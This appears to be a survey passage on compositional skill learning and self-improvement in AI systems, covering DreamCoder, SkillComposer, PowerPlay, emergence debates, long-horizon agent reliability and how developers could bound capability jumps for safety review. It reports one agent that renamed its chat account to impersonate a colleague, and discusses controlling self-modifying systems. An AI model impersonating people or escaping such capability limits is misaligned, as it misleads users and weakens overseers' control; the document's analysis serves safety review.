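In one experiment, DreamCoder worked on 109 tasks with lists of numbers and added about 20 routines to its library. It first learned to select the items that meet a condition, then used this to find the largest number, then the n-th largest, and finally to sort a list. The sorting program makes five calls to the library, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The same program written in the original instructions needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years.

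DreamCoder also learned to solve text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". Given ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of 108 problems from a programming competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

A larger library takes longer to search, but DreamCoder's network offsets this by ruling out most of the choices at each step. The full system did better on new problems than versions that had no network, added no new routines, or stored whole solutions instead of extracting shared code.

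### Written skills for language agents

Current language agents (language models that act through software tools) often keep skills as written instructions. In *SkillComposer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each skill has a name, a description of when to use it, and a procedure. A language model with four billion weights writes a skill from the record of an attempt at a task, merges similar skills into more general ones, and revises a skill after a further attempt. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 7,000 examples, keeping only those where the new skill had raised the success rate on test runs.

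They then gave the skills to a larger model with 27 billion weights. The customer-service tasks come from a benchmark called τ²-Bench, and the programming problems from LiveCodeBench:

| Skills available to the larger model | Customer service | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 79.7% |
| A fixed library, written in advance | 83.3% | 78.0% |
| A skill written and revised during each task | 88.0% | 83.1% |
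| The same, but with a writer that had no special training | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| A skill from the library, revised during each task | 87.0% | 82.9% |

The best gains on the two benchmarks were 4.5 and 3.4 percentage points. The model improved only when the writer revised a skill during the task, which also gave the model several more attempts. Special training for the writer accounts for 1.7 points of the gain on each benchmark, and the rest could come from the skills, the extra attempts or both. Because the fixed library produced no gain, these results are weak evidence that accumulating skills makes an agent more capable.

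### Inspection

Reviewers can read DreamCoder's sorting program as "take the n-th largest number, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on". To check it, they also have to check the routine that finds the n-th largest number and the routines it calls, but they only have to check each routine once. The neural network that guides the search is as hard to read as any other, but it only affects which programs DreamCoder finds, not what a stored program does.

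Written instructions are easy to read, but their effect depends on the model that follows them. SkillComposer's fixed library raised a four-billion-parameter model's customer-service score from 79.5% to 81.0% but slightly lowered the larger model's score. A reviewer who approved the text would still have to test it with each model.

When a system stores skills in its weights, reviewers can read the new training examples before each round, but the examples don't show the limits of what the system will learn. The addition networks learned to handle carries between blocks even though the filter had removed every example of them. The networks that looked for runs, however, failed on the cases their filter had removed.

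### Forgetting

Every training update can change weights that older skills use. Lee and colleagues therefore kept all the earlier data and drew half of each round's examples from it. *Compositional Self-Improvement* also mixed old problems into each round. Training on old material makes forgetting less likely but doesn't rule it out.

PowerPlay's basic version rejects any change that breaks an old task, so the solver is guaranteed to keep its recorded skills, whether it is a program or a network. If the surroundings can change, the new solver must reproduce the old actions on recorded inputs. This shows that it has kept the behaviour, but not that the behaviour still works. Schmidhuber also describes a looser version that may forget a task if average performance improves.

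A library of fixed programs can avoid forgetting more simply, by never changing old code. But SkillComposer replaces two skills with one when it merges them. While training the writer, Zhang and colleagues tested merged skills on the tasks the original skills came from. The procedure for building a library has no such test, so a merge can lose a detail that one of the tasks needed.

### Errors that build up

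In self-training, wrong answers in one round make the next round's answers worse, and accuracy can eventually collapse. Lee and colleagues studied this by adding deliberate mistakes to the training data for addition. Missing digits and small changes near the end of a number, which resemble the network's own mistakes, did more damage than random answers. Networks tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five. They also memorised mistakes in their training data and became less likely to correct them over time, but they could still learn to add longer numbers.

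In a program library, a faulty routine can affect every program that calls it. DreamCoder reduces this risk by taking new routines only from programs that pass all of a task's examples. The list tasks had 15 examples each, so a routine could still be wrong in cases those examples didn't cover. Someone who finds the fault can correct it in one place. It is harder to edit a wrong answer out of a network's weights, and retraining from an earlier round means repeating all the rounds after it.

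### Dependence on an outside checker

DreamCoder needs correct outputs for the examples in every task, and PowerPlay needs each invented task to come with a test of whether the solver has succeeded. In Lee and colleagues' method, people chose the order of difficulty and generated the problems, but no one marked the answers after the first stage. In the maze task, agreement among three networks worked about as well as a program that checked the paths.

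Their fastest results also used correct answers indirectly. As training went on, the networks could handle problems further and further beyond their training data, so the researchers let them add several lengths per round. This cut the rounds needed to reach 10 × 10 multiplication from 41 to 19. For addition and copying, they chose the new lengths by checking where accuracy on test problems exceeded 99%, and they note that this information is usually unavailable in practice. A fixed limit on new digits per round would block some of these later steps, much as a limit on extra hops would in Wang and colleagues' task.

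*Compositional Self-Improvement* relies on people to divide the problems and recognize when the joining rule fails. The paper leaves open how a system could discover this for itself. SkillComposer can revise skills without feedback on whether an attempt succeeded, but only after its skill writer has trained on examples selected by measured success.

All these checks detect wrong answers or lost skills, but a safety reviewer would also want to know about unwanted new skills. Schmidhuber notes that a solver that has learned a known set of tasks can usually solve many others that nobody has tested. PowerPlay must try some of them to confirm that its next task is new, but it has no rule against learning a dangerous one. He advises against running a general version uncontrolled on a network of internet-connected computers, because it would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict. Reviewers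 could add forbidden tasks to the test and reject any solver that passes one, but this would catch only the abilities they thought to list.

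## Small steps in skill and sudden jumps in capability

One more round of self-training, or one more routine in a library, may add very little to a system, but how much its abilities grow as a result depends on how many skills its tasks combine.

Suppose a task needs n skills, the system gets each one right with probability q, and its mistakes are independent. If it never goes wrong in combining the skills, it completes the task with probability qⁿ:

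| Reliability of each skill (q) | Success with 4 skills | Success with 20 skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.0001% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 0.08% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

Each row adds 0.1 to the reliability of every skill. On the four-skill task, the first step gains 7 percentage points and the last gains 34. On the 20-skill task, the first four steps together gain 12 points and the last gains 88. A reviewer who allowed skill reliability to rise by at most 0.1 per step would have approved all five steps.

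The skills don't have to improve together. If three skills work 95% of the time and the fourth 5% of the time, the system completes the task 4% of the time. Bringing the fourth up to 95% raises that to 81%.

### Learning to draw a small blue triangle

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this effect in a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. They trained it on 5,000 images of circles and triangles, each either red or blue and either large or small. The images covered four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one property. The hardest test was the small blue triangle, which differs from every training combination in at least two properties.

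Separate classifiers estimated the probabilities that each generated image had the right shape, the right colour and the right size, and the researchers multiplied the three probabilities. The model learned rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the data, but it drew almost everything in red until about the tenth. At around the 20th pass it could draw combinations that differed from the training data in one property, and the small blue triangle appeared suddenly at around the 40th.

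Averaging the numbers for shape, size and colour instead of multiplying them made progress look smooth. If shape and size are perfect and colour improves from 0.1 to 0.9, the average rises only from 0.70 to 0.97, while the product rises from 0.1 to 0.9, exactly as colour does. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the slowest skill holds back the whole task than that several gradual improvements multiply into a jump. The researchers saw a similar order of learning with photographs of faces, though one untrained combination appeared earlier than expected.

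Their formula describes the more general case. Suppose a model has a probability p of learning each of n skills in any one time step, learns them independently and never forgets them. It has learned a given skill by time t with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ, so it has learned all of them with probability

P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01, this gives:

| Skills in the task | 5% chance of having them all | 50% chance | 95% chance |
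|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 6 | Step 69 | Step 299 |
| 4 | Step 64 | Step 183 | Step 435 |
| 16 | Step 176 | Step 315 | Step 572 |
| 64 | Step 307 | Step 451 | Step 710 |

The rise from 5% to 95% takes at least as long with more skills, but it looks more sudden because a longer period of apparent failure comes before it. Quadrupling the number of skills delays the halfway point by fewer than 140 steps, so a model that keeps training learns very large combinations soon after small ones. Okawa and colleagues expect an "explosion of capabilities" for this reason.

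The formula assumes that a model can combine skills as soon as it has them, which many networks in earlier experiments could not do. If the model combines skills correctly with probability c, its success rate is c × qⁿ. A transform that raises c improves every composite task at once without changing scores on tests of the atomic skills. RL on two-function chains had roughly this effect on Yuan's model.

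### Reliability over many steps

Repeating one skill many times multiplies probabilities in the same way. If a model completes each step with probability p, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it completes N steps with probability pᴺ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the length H at which its success rate falls to s:

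H = ln(s)/ln(p).

A model that is 99% reliable per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Raising its reliability to 99.9% per step, a gain of less than one percentage point, extends that length to about 693 steps.

To test the assumption of constant reliability, the researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but when they had to answer directly, even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant reliability of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

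Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. The more wrong answers the researchers put into the earlier turns, the lower the accuracy was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Versions of the Qwen3 model trained to reason in writing before each answer did not have this problem.

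In another test, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 words in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120. If errors were independent, that would mean about 99.99% and 99.81% accuracy per step. A short test could hardly distinguish the two models, even though GPT-5 could handle 18 times as many steps. However, adding is an unusually simple task, and a model may not need to carry out all the steps in sequence because it can add parts of a list separately.

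### Where independence fails

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need. If so, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long.

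Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data on success by task length can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 10% risk of failure per minute on half of all tasks and 1% on the rest. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 4.2 minutes and 50% of the time on tasks of about 17.4 minutes, a ratio of roughly one to four, although the risk never changes within any task.

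Zhao proposes comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on one task as to succeed once on a task twice as long. If the risk falls as the agent progresses, the equivalent task is more than twice as long, and if it rises, less than twice. For five leading models in METR's older data, the comparison suggests a rising risk, but this depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The apparent rise could also mean that human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI system.

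The structure of a task also matters. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that success rates fell roughly geometrically with task length across 10,664 runs. They fell most steeply on a cipher task, where one early mistake makes every later step wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls the assumption of independent errors a useful baseline but not a confirmed law, and describes evidence that runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course.

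*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of the second kind. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

A language model analysed 95 failed runs. Half of the original errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents notice and repair their mistakes.

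Better error correction could greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. If an agent is 99% reliable per step but learns to catch and undo 90% of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. The task length it has a 50% chance of completing rises from 69 steps to 693, though it has gained only one new skill and is no better at any of the original steps.

### Links between skills

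Some skills are also prerequisites for learning others. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) arranges skills in levels. Its idealised language model acquires a skill once it has learned a related concept from its training texts and has all the prerequisites on the level below. Two skills on the same level become linked if they appear together often enough in the training data and the model has the prerequisites for both. The model can then combine any skills connected by a path of links, even if no training text contained that combination.

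If links form at random and there is less than one per skill on average, the skills stay in small clusters. Above one, a large cluster forms. Its share of all the skills, γ, satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−dγ),

where d is the average number of links per skill. A task with m skills is within reach if all of them are in this cluster, which happens with probability γᵐ.

| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the large cluster | Chance that 4 skills are all in it |
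|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 0 | About 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 12% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |

With 1,000 skills, raising the average from 0.9 links per skill to 2 takes 550 new links out of 499,500 possible ones. A single new link between two separate clusters of 100 skills each can let the model combine 10,000 new pairs of skills at once.

The theory also explains why accuracy might stop rising and then start again. In one numerical example, 40% of a task's parts need skills near level 20, another 40% need skills near level 60, and the rest need skills near level 95. As the model grows, accuracy rises when each group of skills becomes connected and stays flat in between. Under this theory, a plateau may be a sign that another jump is coming.

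Nayak and Varshney did not train any models to test the theory, and its assumption about paths is doubtful. The assumption implies that a model that has seen A with B and B with C can combine A with C, but Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model usually failed to do almost exactly this with sentence transformations. The theory shows how a few new links could have a large effect, but not that they do in real language models.

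### Jumps that depend on the scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) popularised the term "emergent" for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of all-or-nothing scoring. More than 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two metrics that give no credit for a partly correct answer.

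They again explain the jumps by multiplying probabilities. If an answer has five tokens and a model's accuracy per token rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of a perfect answer rises from 3% to 59%. The average number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the improvement, from 2.5 to 0.5. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth curves. They also found that small models with apparent scores of zero were sometimes right, which only a larger test could reveal. They do not claim that real jumps never happen.

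Jason Wei, who worked on the 2022 paper, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often need the exact answer. He argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He also pointed to tasks where scores rise sharply even with partial credit.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares sudden jumps in capability to an athlete learning to clear a hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly. Someone who knows to measure height can anticipate success. For many real tasks, though, nobody knows what the parts are until someone has solved the whole task, so there is no equivalent measure.

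Other evidence suggests that some thresholds don't depend on the scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their average error in predicting text. On four harder tests, including examination questions and school mathematics, models did no better than chance until this error fell to about 2.2. The same threshold appeared when the examination questions were scored by the probability that models gave to the right answer. Past the threshold, performance climbed gradually, so this is stronger evidence for a starting point that is hard to predict than for a sudden leap.

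*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the claim that the jumps disappear under other scores, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested. Both kinds of score are useful to a safety reviewer. Partial credit can give early warning that a system is getting close to being able to do a dangerous task, and the all-or-nothing score shows whether it already can.

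### An index and a benchmark in 2026

Progress can look steady on one measure and abrupt on another. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. According to its September 2026 data insight on the index's trend, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that OpenAI model a score of 167.

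Over roughly the same half year, AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which people can solve every environment, rose from below 1% to above 60%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) reports a best score of 0.50% at release. Its *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports 30.16% for Anthropic's model of that name, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

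This contrast does not show that the newer models had learned to combine skills. An index built from many tests hides a jump in any one of them, whatever caused it. The models also differed in many ways, and these pages do not include measurements of the separate skills that the benchmark requires. The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a setup that used OpenAI's context-management features.

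### What else a developer would have to bound

A limit on the complexity of each change does not limit what the system can newly do. The most direct addition is a limit on how much success on whole tasks can rise. If Sᵢ(x) is the success rate of system Mᵢ on task x, the developer would require

Sᵢ(x) − Sᵢ₋₁(x) ≤ δ

for every task x in a chosen set of dangerous ones. This is a different restriction from a fixed limit on skill. With 20 skills and δ set at 10 percentage points, the developer could raise the reliability of each skill from 0.5 to 0.89 in one step, but from 0.9 only to about 0.93 in the next.

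The first of those steps would leave the system just short of a rapid rise, so the developer would also have to monitor its component skills. For long tasks, the error rate is a better guide than accuracy. Cutting it by a fifth lengthens the tasks a system can complete by about a quarter, whether accuracy starts at 99% or 99.99%. The rate must count only the errors that remain after the system has corrected its own mistakes. A cap on how many steps an agent may take without human approval would limit long tasks more directly, provided users can't get around it by joining several runs.

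Links between skills are harder to limit because there are so many combinations to test. A system with 20 skills has 4,845 possible combinations of four. The developer could test a random sample of these after each change. If the system failed on all 300 combinations in a sample, the developer could be 95% confident that it would fail on at least 99% of the total. It might still be able to handle as many as 48.
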